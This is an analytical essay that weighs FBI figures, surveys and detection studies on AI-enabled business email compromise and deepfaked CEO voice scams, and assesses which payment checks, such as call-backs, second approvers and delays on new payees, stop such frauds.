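The FBI received about a million complaints in 2025 and tagged 22,364 of them as AI-related. Losses in those complaints totaled $893 million, most of which did not involve companies' payments. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million. People aged 60 or over lost $352 million across all types of crime.

The table compares AI-tagged losses with all losses for several crimes. The percentages were calculated from the FBI's totals.

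| Crime | AI-tagged complaints | AI-tagged losses | All losses | AI-tagged share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $122 million | 2.4% |
| Romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| BEC | 135 | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
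| Tech-support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise ranks second by AI-tagged losses only because its overall losses are so large. Victims of investment fraud were far more likely to mention AI, and the FBI describes investment scammers using it to hold thousands of conversations at once and to fake celebrity endorsements.

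The average loss was about $224,000 in the 135 AI-tagged BEC complaints and about $122,000 in the rest. AI may have helped criminals steal more, but victims of larger frauds may also be more likely to mention AI because they investigate more thoroughly and write more detailed complaints. With so few cases, a handful of large losses could also explain the difference.

The FBI's breakdown by crime type covers about $799 million of the $893 million in AI-tagged losses, leaving about $95 million without a crime type. Even if all of that were BEC, the AI-tagged share of BEC losses would rise only to about 4%.

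### How a complaint gets the tag

The FBI applies the tag when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The reference can be a victim's guess, and nobody has to establish that the criminal used AI. The tag is therefore not enough to support the report's description of the $30 million as losses to BEC scams "involving AI".

The tag can therefore include scams that didn't use AI. Someone who puts money into a fake "AI trading robot" will probably mention AI in the complaint, even if the scammer used nothing more advanced than a website. This overcounting should be worse for investment fraud than for BEC, because a scammer posing as a boss has no reason to mention AI.

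The $30 million also covers more than deepfakes. The FBI's account of AI in BEC includes both voice cloning and chatbots that write official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name, with no separate figures for the two. Not all BEC involves impersonating a boss. In August 2025, people buying a home wired more than $449,000 after an email that seemed to come from their lawyers.

Fake-boss scams that used a cloned voice or a swapped face must therefore account for only part of the $30 million. The only loss figure that the FBI ties specifically to voice cloning is the over $5 million that victims lost to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble.

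### Whether the FBI's figure is too low

The FBI thinks its AI figures are too low. It notes that investment scams cost more than $8 billion in all, but only $632 million of that was in complaints tagged as involving AI, and it concludes that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved in scams". SecureWorld also describes the $893 million as a minimum.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't support it, because the gap between $632 million and $8 billion would be the same if the other scammers had used no AI. A better argument is that victims often can't tell whether AI was used. An email written by a chatbot looks like any other well-written email, and an accountant who followed its instructions would have no reason to mention AI to the FBI.

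This argument is weaker for cloned voices. Once a company discovers the fraud, it knows that the chief executive never made the call. The employee will probably remember that the caller sounded very much like the boss, and after several years of news about deepfakes, somebody is likely to suspect AI. So the FBI's count should miss a smaller share of voice clones than of AI-written emails. It could still miss many, because a victim can report "a caller who sounded exactly like our chief executive" without mentioning AI.

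The $129 million scheme alleged in New York provides a partial check on the FBI's 2025 total for AI-tagged BEC losses. Spread evenly over the scheme's 20 months, from July 2024 to February 2026, its losses come to about $77 million a year, two and a half times the FBI's total. At that rate, one group would have stolen more with AI in 2025 than the FBI's total for all groups combined.

But the two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because many of the victims were not American. The U.S. Department of Justice describes them as companies "all over the world", and a British company had the largest itemised loss, $11.6 million. Foreign victims can complain to the FBI, and complaints from more than 200 countries made up almost $1.6 billion of the losses it recorded for 2025, but a British company would probably go to the British police first. (Because the FBI's losses include foreign victims',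 HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* is slightly wrong to present the $893 million as a cost to Americans.)

Eight of the 20 months fell outside 2025, and the group may have stolen much of the money in those months. Some victims may never have filed a complaint, or may have filed one without mentioning AI.

Prosecutors itemise $20.4 million in losses at five American companies, or about $12 million a year. If American companies bore the same share of the full $129 million as of the itemised losses, they lost about $49 million a year to this group alone. That would exceed the FBI's $30 million, so an undercount is likely, though not proven, because the itemised losses alone would fit within the FBI's figure.

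Adding the group's $77 million to the AI-tagged total would raise AI's share of BEC losses from 1% to about 3.5%. For the share to reach 10%, the FBI would have to have failed to tag three or four groups of this size. That isn't impossible, but it seems unlikely that prosecutors and the press would also have missed so many very large frauds.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises a report by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, which put the "true" cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. This is much larger than the FBI's $893 million, but it adds nothing on AI's share of the losses. The group's estimate for all online crime, $148.2 billion, is 7.1 times the total reported to the FBI, and multiplying $893 million by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion. The same multiplier reproduces the group's figure for cryptocurrency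 losses.

The multiplier accounts for victims who never complain, but using it means assuming that they would have mentioned AI as often as those who do. Applied to BEC, it would raise the AI-tagged losses to about $215 million and the total to about $21.6 billion, leaving AI's share at 1%. The multiplier is probably too high for BEC, because a company that has lost a six-figure sum has more reason to contact the authorities than someone who has lost $50 to a fake shop.

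### Surveys of security chiefs

Deepfake attacks appear far more common in surveys than 135 complaints would suggest. The best-known figure, 41%, comes from a Gartner survey of 297 senior security leaders between March and May 2026. It is the share who had seen at least one incident involving a deepfake during an employee's audio call in the previous 12 months, while 36% had seen one during a video call (Gibson, 2026, *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise*).

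The 41% figure covers audio calls only, but it is often quoted without that limit. *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026), for example, gives it as the share of security chiefs who reported any deepfake incident aimed at manipulating people. The share who had seen an audio or video incident must be between 41%, if everyone with a video incident also had an audio one, and 77%, if nobody had both.

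Gartner's survey (2025) gave a higher figure because it also counted attacks on automated processes. It found that 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack. A fake face that gets past an identity check could count as an attack on an automated process, even though no employee was involved.

None of these percentages measures money lost. A company counts even if its only incident was one suspicious call and the employee hung up, so the surveys and the FBI's figures can both be right. If only 1,000 American companies had a security chief, 41% would mean that 410 of them received at least one deepfaked call in a year, three times the number of AI-tagged BEC complaints. Most of those calls could have failed, and most companies don't report a failed call to the FBI.

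Pindrop, a company that sells voice security and deepfake detection, surveyed more than 250 American security leaders. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 74% of them had encountered a suspected deepfake attack in the past year, and a quarter of those said it had cost over $1 million.

If the survey had exactly 250 respondents, about 185 had encountered an attack and about 46 had lost over $1 million. Those 46 companies alone would have lost at least $46 million, about 1.5 times the FBI's AI-tagged total for business email compromise in all of 2025.

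Part of the explanation is that Pindrop's figure, according to Palmer, includes clean-up and staff time spent responding, as well as direct losses. A company could spend a large sum on investigators and lawyers even if the criminals got nothing. The FBI's BEC figure, by contrast, mainly covers stolen payments. Pindrop also asked about suspected deepfakes of any kind, which could include a fake job applicant in a video interview. The article is inconsistent about whether the $1 million refers to a single incident or a company's total.

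These differences may not explain the whole gap. Forty-six companies losing over $1 million each is a lot for such a small sample, and if even a tenth of that money went to criminals, the FBI must be missing a lot of the losses. But security leaders whose companies lost a lot to deepfakes may be more willing to answer a survey about them, so the result can't safely be scaled up to all American companies.

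### Estimates of a billion dollars

Surfshark, a VPN company, estimates that deepfake fraud cost victims more than $1 billion in 2025, up from $35 million in 2020. Palmer (2026) cites both figures in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* to show how fast the problem is growing.

Surfshark's figure for 2020 is the same amount that the Japanese company's Hong Kong branch lost to a cloned voice that year. So Surfshark may be adding up losses from publicised cases, with only one large case for 2020. If so, its totals would miss every fraud that victims kept quiet, and part of the growth since 2020 would come from journalists and police paying more attention to deepfakes.

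Surfshark is also linked to NordStellar through a 2022 merger with NordStellar's owner, Nord Security, although the merged companies kept separate brands. Agreement between Surfshark's and NordStellar's findings is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated companies would be.

Another commonly cited figure is $347 million in deepfake losses for a single quarter of 2025. It seems to come from Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning and deepfake detection. At that rate, losses would total about $1.4 billion a year.

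Both estimates are closer to the FBI's $893 million total for all AI-related crime than to its $30 million for BEC. That makes sense if they too consist largely of investment scams and other frauds against individuals. BEC made up 3.4% of the FBI's AI-related losses, and the same share of Surfshark's $1 billion would be $34 million, close to the FBI's figure. The match proves little, because Surfshark's mix of crimes may be different, but a billion-dollar total for deepfakes is compatible with a small total for BEC.

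### What a wave of fake bosses would look like

According to the FBI, complaints about criminals posing as government officials rose by 87% in 2025, and the losses nearly doubled, from $406 million to $798 million. Less than 1% of those losses came from complaints tagged as involving AI, so impersonation fraud can grow quickly without much sign of AI.

BEC has not grown like that. The averages and shares in this table were calculated from the FBI's totals.

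| Year | BEC complaints | BEC losses | Average loss | Share of all reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.947 billion | $137,000 | 24% |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.770 billion | $129,000 | 17% |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.047 billion | $123,000 | 15% |

Losses from business email compromise (BEC) rose by 10% in 2025, while losses from all crimes reported to the FBI rose by 26%. The average BEC loss also fell for the second year running. If deepfakes were causing many new fake-boss scams, the average should have risen, because those scams usually aim for large transfers.

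This is fairly good evidence that deepfakes hadn't transformed BEC by the end of 2025. But the surge NordStellar reported began later, and total BEC losses are so large that the start of a rise in deepfake fraud wouldn't be visible in them. If AI-tagged BEC losses grew 3.3-fold in 2026, as the monthly rate of posts did, they would rise by $70 million to about $100 million. That would add only 2.3% to total BEC losses, and even a tenfold increase would add only 9%. By comparison, total BEC losses fell by 6% in 2024 and rose by 10% in 2025, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI.

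The AI-tagged total would show such a change much more clearly. The FBI published its 2025 report in April 2026, so its 2026 figures should arrive in spring 2027. A rise in the AI-tagged total won't be conclusive on its own, because victims may just become more likely to mention AI. Comparing types of crime would help distinguish greater use of AI from greater awareness of it. If AI-tagged losses triple for BEC, romance fraud and tech-support fraud alike, greater awareness could explain much of the rise, whereas a tripling for BEC with little change elsewhere would make NordStellar's warning considerably more credible.

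Gartner's surveys give an earlier indication, and they show no surge in deepfake attacks. In spring 2026, 41% of respondents reported deepfaked audio calls. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) put the share at 43% a year earlier. The share reporting deepfaked video calls went from 37% to 36%. (Another version of the 2025 results gives 44% for audio and 36% for video.) With samples of about 300, chance could produce a difference of up to eight points between the two years, so a modest rise could have gone unnoticed.

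A threefold rise in attempts would be easier to detect. If attempts hit companies at random, an average of about 0.56 attempts per company per year means that 43% of companies get at least one. If attempts had risen 3.3-fold in January 2026, the average over the 12 months to mid-April would have been about 0.94, and about 61% of companies would have had at least one, but Gartner found 41%.

The calculation is rough because criminals often return to the same targets, which adds attempts without adding many new companies to the count, and because Gartner may have worded its questions differently in the two years. The survey also ended in May 2026, too soon to include frauds by people who bought a deepfake tool that spring and took months to use it. The calculation is still evidence that fake calls to companies did not increase nearly as fast as the posts during the period NordStellar studied.

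## Whether employees, detectors and payment checks stop a fake boss

More fake-boss calls would increase losses mainly at companies where an employee can send money just because the boss seems to have asked for it. People can't reliably spot a good fake voice or video, and automated detectors are much less accurate outside the laboratory. But a company can stop the payment without spotting the fake, for example by phoning the boss on a number it already has.

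### How well people spot fakes

For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Players heard one clip at a time, could replay it as often as they liked, and decided whether it was real. They correctly identified 71.2% of the fake clips and 64.1% of the real ones. They did worst on fakes from commercial voice services, which a scammer can easily buy, catching only 61.3% of them.

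In a similar game in 2021, players were right about 72.9% of fakes and 72.7% of real clips. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the signs of a fake but have become more suspicious of real speech. If that were the only change, the recent players should have caught more fakes, but they caught slightly fewer. People's ability to tell fake speech from real speech has therefore probably declined, though the two games used different clips.

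An employee on the phone usually wonders whether the caller is the boss, and may never consider whether the voice is synthetic. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both judgments on 604 people. One group heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were clones. The median listener judged a clone and its real speaker to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person. A second group judged whether each voice was AI-generated, and identified 61% of the clones.

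In a larger study, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), listeners accepted voice clones about 85% as often as real voices, much as in the Barrington study. The 1,290 listeners heard recordings of 100 public figures and judged a clone and its real speaker to be different people in 41% of responses. That figure alone overstates how well they detected clones, because they also judged two real recordings of one speaker to be different people in 31% of responses.

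Most of these listeners didn't know the speakers, whereas an accountant may have heard the boss every week for years. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* plausibly suggests that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the voice well, but familiarity doesn't always help. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it as fake only 37% of the time.

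How well people spot fake video depends largely on the type of fake. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed people silent five-second clips of someone speaking to a camera or an audience. Viewers spotted only 52.6% of the videos that recent AI models had generated from scratch, little better than guessing. They spotted 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections made mostly by altering faces or lip movements. Those collections are closer to the live face swaps that criminals can buy.

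Two smaller studies found similar rates. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people caught 72% of deepfake videos, and in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people caught 73%. Participants in the first study were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, although they made more mistakes on the deepfakes. An employee's confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip a check.

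### How a live call differs from a test

A fake voice is probably harder to catch at work than in a listening test. People taking a test know that fakes are coming, often hear as many fake clips as real ones and lose nothing by being wrong. An employee who picks up the phone expects a real person, hears the voice through a line that hides flaws and may be afraid of annoying the boss.

Other differences favour the employee. A call lasts longer than a test clip, and Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately. The employee can also ask questions, and the request may seem odd.

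Distraction did not generally make people worse at spotting cloned voices in a study by Gohsen and colleagues, who gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders. But a memory task is much less stressful than refusing an order from a chief executive.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 people on voice clips that used scripts from typical phone scams. They correctly identified only 37.5% of the clips as human or AI, which is worse than guessing. The test was small and used generic AI voices, so nobody had to recognise a boss's voice. The human speakers were also reading from scripts, which may have made them sound artificial. Most participants mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI.

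Even someone who believes the voice may refuse to pay. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls. Overall, 16.5% would or might have complied, and the share was as high as 36% when the caller posed as a relative in distress. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), phone scams succeeded 6.6% of the time and email scams 48.3%. Distrust was the most common reason for saying no to a caller. Neither study's figures measure how an accountant would respond to the boss's voice, which may not arouse the distrust people feel towards strangers.

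*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closer to that situation. Its 14 participants were pairs of relatives or friends, and one person in each pair received a scam call in the other's cloned voice and from the other's number. The voice and number together were highly persuasive. The security company NCC Group tried live voice conversion on real organisations and got employees to disclose confidential information, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Warn AI Can Clone Voices Within Minutes*. These tests show that a cloned voice can deceive employees and people who know the speaker, but they are too limited to estimate how often it would lead to a payment.

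Heiding and colleagues see the main danger in the lower cost of scam calls. They calculate that calls by human operators lose money at American wages, while calls by several of the AI models would make a profit. If the success rate stays the same, ten times as many calls will find roughly ten times as many victims. A fake-boss scam needs more research per target than a mass-market call, so its volume should grow more slowly, but each success brings in far more money.

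### Automated detectors

In Müller and Choong's listening game, an automated detector judged the same clips and was right 94.5% of the time. That would make it far better than the human players, but Müller and Choong warn that detectors often fail on voice systems they haven't met before. (Müller also works for the detection company Resemble AI.)

Detectors do much worse on fakes found in real use. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on audio, video and images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. The researchers scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. One well-known audio detector, AASIST, fell from 1.00 on its original test to 0.43. On average, the AUC of freely available detectors fell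 by 50% for video and 48% for audio.

Commercial detectors did better. At the end of 2024, the best correctly classified 78% of videos and 89% of audio clips. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers relied partly on commercial detectors to decide which clips were fake.

More recent tests found the same weakness. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors on their new AI-generated clips. The detector that had done best on altered faces, with an AUC of 0.94, scored 0.50 on the new clips, and the best of the nine scored only 0.70. All nine were trained on an older collection of altered faces, so they might do better against a live face swap than against these wholly generated videos. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) reports that academic and government detectors also performed poorly on political deepfakes from social media.

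A detector can pass a test by learning the quirks of the test material. If all the fakes in a collection come from the same few programs, for example, the detector may learn to recognise those programs' output instead of fakes in general. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the apparent progress in detection to such shortcuts.

A phone line also compresses the sound, which removes some of the detail that detectors rely on. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, measured the effect on a simple detector that used 36 features of the voice. Compression raised its equal error rate (its error rate when set to miss fakes as often as it wrongly flags real speech) from 9.5% to 23.5%. A version with only four features went from 17.0% to 22.9%, so the extra 32 features gave no advantage after compression.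 More advanced detectors may do better, but there is little public evidence. One test organiser, Podonos, has released phone-quality versions of its 4,524 clips, but nobody had published results on them when the vendor paper *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) came out.

Researchers have rarely studied deepfakes in live calls of any kind. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. None focused mainly on real-time fakes, and 276 concerned videos of public figures. The 111 papers on faked voices dealt almost entirely with recordings.

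False alarms would make even a fairly good detector less useful. The results for the best commercial audio detector imply that it caught 84% of fakes and wrongly flagged about 7% of real clips. If a finance department takes 1,000 genuine calls for every fake one, a detector with those error rates would raise about 70 false alarms per fake. Staff would soon ignore it. A company could reduce the number of false alarms by running the detector only on calls that ask for money.

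An alarm also has to change what the employee does. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, point out that a perfect detector would still fail if its warning came after the transfer or the employee disregarded it. They propose measuring the share of attacks a defence stops before the employee acts and the share of genuine requests it lets through without unnecessary disruption. Those are the right measures for a company, and a defence can do well on both without analysing the voice.

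### Four checks on one payment

Suppose an accountant at a manufacturing company gets a call at 3 p.m. from someone who sounds exactly like the chief executive. The caller says the company is secretly buying a competitor, and the deal will collapse unless a law firm receives $900,000 by 5 p.m. The company has never paid money into the law firm's account before, and the accountant doesn't doubt the voice.

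Four checks could still stop the transfer:

| Check | How it stops the $900,000 | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A question only the real person can answer | The accountant asks what the two of them agreed after last week's budget meeting, and the caller doesn't know. | The criminals have read the answer in stolen emails, or the caller gets angry and the accountant drops the question. |
| A call-back to a number on file | The accountant hangs up and dials the chief executive's number from the company directory. The real chief executive has never heard of the deal. | The accountant dials a number the caller supplied, or gets no answer and pays anyway. The criminals may also control the chief executive's line. |
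| A second approver | The bank won't release the money until the finance director approves it, and the finance director asks to see the contract. | The finance director trusts the accountant and approves without looking, or has had a fake call too. |
| A delay on new payees | The company holds the first payment to any new account for two days. On Wednesday the accountant mentions the deal to the real chief executive. | The accountant keeps the secret for two days, or somebody overrides the delay because the deal is urgent. |

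The first two checks depend on the accountant being willing to challenge the caller. The company can build the other two into its banking software, so they still apply when the caller has completely convinced the accountant. In the alleged $129 million scheme, operations staff stopped one payment after a deceived colleague had authorised it.

Several checks are better than one, but they may fail together. Suppose a company uses four checks and each misses one fraud in five. If the failures were unrelated, all four would miss only one fraud in 625. Now suppose the accountant can waive every check when the request seems to come from the chief executive, and does so one time in ten. More than 10% of the frauds will then succeed, however many checks the company adds. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why the most valuable rule may be that nobody, including the chief executive, can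 waive the checks.

The rule also makes it easier for the accountant to ask the boss for proof of identity. The request can seem insulting, but a check that applies to everyone isn't personal. A real chief executive who helped write the rule should be pleased when the accountant follows it.

A two-day payment delay could hold up a genuine deal, and requiring a second approver takes up somebody's time. Companies can limit these problems by applying the slower checks only to payments above a certain amount or only to new accounts. A criminal who knows the limit can ask for slightly less, but that at least reduces the loss.

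### Whether voice cloning defeats call-backs

Calling back a known number is still one of the cheapest defences companies have, because cloning a voice doesn't give a criminal control of the phone line. SecureWorld confuses the two in its advice on the FBI's 2025 figures, telling security teams that a call-back to a "known" number is "no longer a reliable verification signal" because criminals can clone voices.

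An incoming call proves very little about who is calling, because criminals can clone the boss's voice and fake the number on the employee's screen (spoofing). Tu, Doupé and colleagues made simulated scam calls to 3,000 people at a university without warning them. Their paper, *Users really do answer telephone scams* (2019), reports that a spoofed number had a significant effect in getting people to reveal their Social Security numbers.

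An accountant can stop the scam by dialing the chief executive's number. The phone network connects the call to whoever holds that number, and cloning a voice doesn't change where the call goes, so the real chief executive answers.

The criminals would also have to take over the phone line. They could persuade the phone company to move the number to their own SIM card, set up call forwarding or break into the target company's phone system. They could also change the number in the company directory before the first call. Each of these methods requires a separate attack on a particular person or company, which a rented voice clone doesn't provide.

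Voice cloning makes a hijacked phone line more dangerous. A criminal who had taken over the chief executive's number used to need to sound like the executive too, and software can now do that. For a very large payment, it is sensible to add a question to the call-back or to confirm the request in person.

Confirming a payment by chat or email carries a similar risk. Google Cloud reports that criminals call company help desks using clones of executives' voices to get the executives' login details. If they succeed, an employee who messages the boss to check a payment may get a reply from the criminals confirming it.

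SecureWorld's own advice is less radical than its remark about call-backs. The same list recommends "out-of-band confirmation" for large transfers, which means checking a request through a different channel from the one it arrived on, and calling a number on file is an obvious way to do that. SecureWorld is right, though, that a familiar voice shouldn't count as proof, even on a call-back.

### The failed call to Ferrari

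In 2024 an executive at the Italian carmaker Ferrari took a call from someone who sounded like Benedetto Vigna, the chief executive. The voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*. The caller said he was using a different mobile number because the matter was confidential. ITPro Today's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO* reports that he spoke of a deal that might run into problems related to China and required a currency-hedge transaction.

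The executive was shocked by the request and then began to notice that the caller's intonation was slightly mechanical. Fortune (2024) reports that the executive said, "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. Ferrari opened an internal investigation but declined to comment, so the details come from unnamed people who knew about the call.

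The voice was good, but its flaws helped raise the executive's suspicions. The question then settled the matter, which further listening could not have done. Even a more natural-sounding clone wouldn't have given the caller the title of the book.

The executive also had advantages that many employees lack. An accountant several levels below the chief executive may have no recent private conversation to ask about, and may not dare to ask. A code word agreed in advance would solve the first problem. Mandiant, a security company that uses cloned voices to test its clients' defences, recommends code words (Astranova and Issa, 2024, *AI-Powered Voice Spoofing for Next-Gen Vishing Attacks*). Calling Vigna back on his usual number would also have worked, and the executive would not have needed to remember a conversation or recognise a fake voice.

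The same approach can work outside payments. Ho and colleagues describe a 2026 Japanese case in which a suspected deepfake job applicant withdrew after learning that the job required in-person attendance. Such cases show that a criminal with a convincing fake may give up when asked for something the fake can't supply, but they don't show how often a check succeeds.

### NordStellar's advice

NordStellar's five recommended measures protect against different parts of a fraud, and some would help the accountant on the phone much more than others.

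**Permission to slow down** is the most useful of them. NordStellar says employees should feel "safe and empowered" to raise concerns and take time over a request. Page reports similar advice from Jessica Barker of the security consultancy Cygenta, who wants staff to be able to question and delay requests, and to report mistakes without fear of blame. Such permission removes the main reason for skipping a check. But the accountant also needs to know what to do with the extra time, because more thought won't expose a perfect clone.

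The evidence that **staff education** helps is mixed. In Müller and Choong's game, players learned after every clip whether they had been right. They scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, but stopped improving after about 20. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but didn't make them better at identifying it.

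Evidence from email scams isn't very encouraging either. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) covers 17 campaigns of simulated phishing emails, sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Anyone who clicked the link immediately saw a page explaining the mistake. Employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails overall, but those who had just clicked and seen the lesson clicked on the next one 20% of the time. A short lesson therefore leaves many of them vulnerable. It may still have helped, because people who click once are probably more careless to begin with and might have clicked even more often without it.

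Training is likely to work better when it teaches a procedure. Employees can practise hanging up and calling a number on file, and this won't become outdated when voice cloning improves. None of these experiments tested such training, so this argument is based on how the check works, not on measured results.

**Dark-web monitoring**, which NordStellar sells, could help before the call. If a monitoring service finds the password to the chief executive's mailbox, the company can change it before criminals read about real deals or learn the answers to private questions. But criminals can take a voice from a conference talk and find the accountant's name on LinkedIn, and neither would appear in a search for leaked data. Monitoring also can't stop a payment once the call has begun. It is a reasonable extra for a company that already has payment checks, but NordStellar goes too far in calling it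 "a critical step".

**Multi-factor authentication** requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when someone logs in. It makes a stolen password much less useful, although attackers can get around it with the help-desk calls that Google Cloud describes. **Network segmentation** divides a company's systems so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. Both protect well against break-ins, and NordStellar recommends them for limiting the damage when attackers get into a network. But a fake-boss scam may involve no break-in, as at Arup. An accountant who has been fooled can log in properly, pass every security check and send the money.

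NordStellar warned of a wave of payment fraud, but its advice tells employees to double-check suspicious requests without explaining how. It doesn't mention call-backs, second approvers or delays on new payees, which are the checks most likely to stop a fraudulent payment. Most businesses could introduce them without buying anything.
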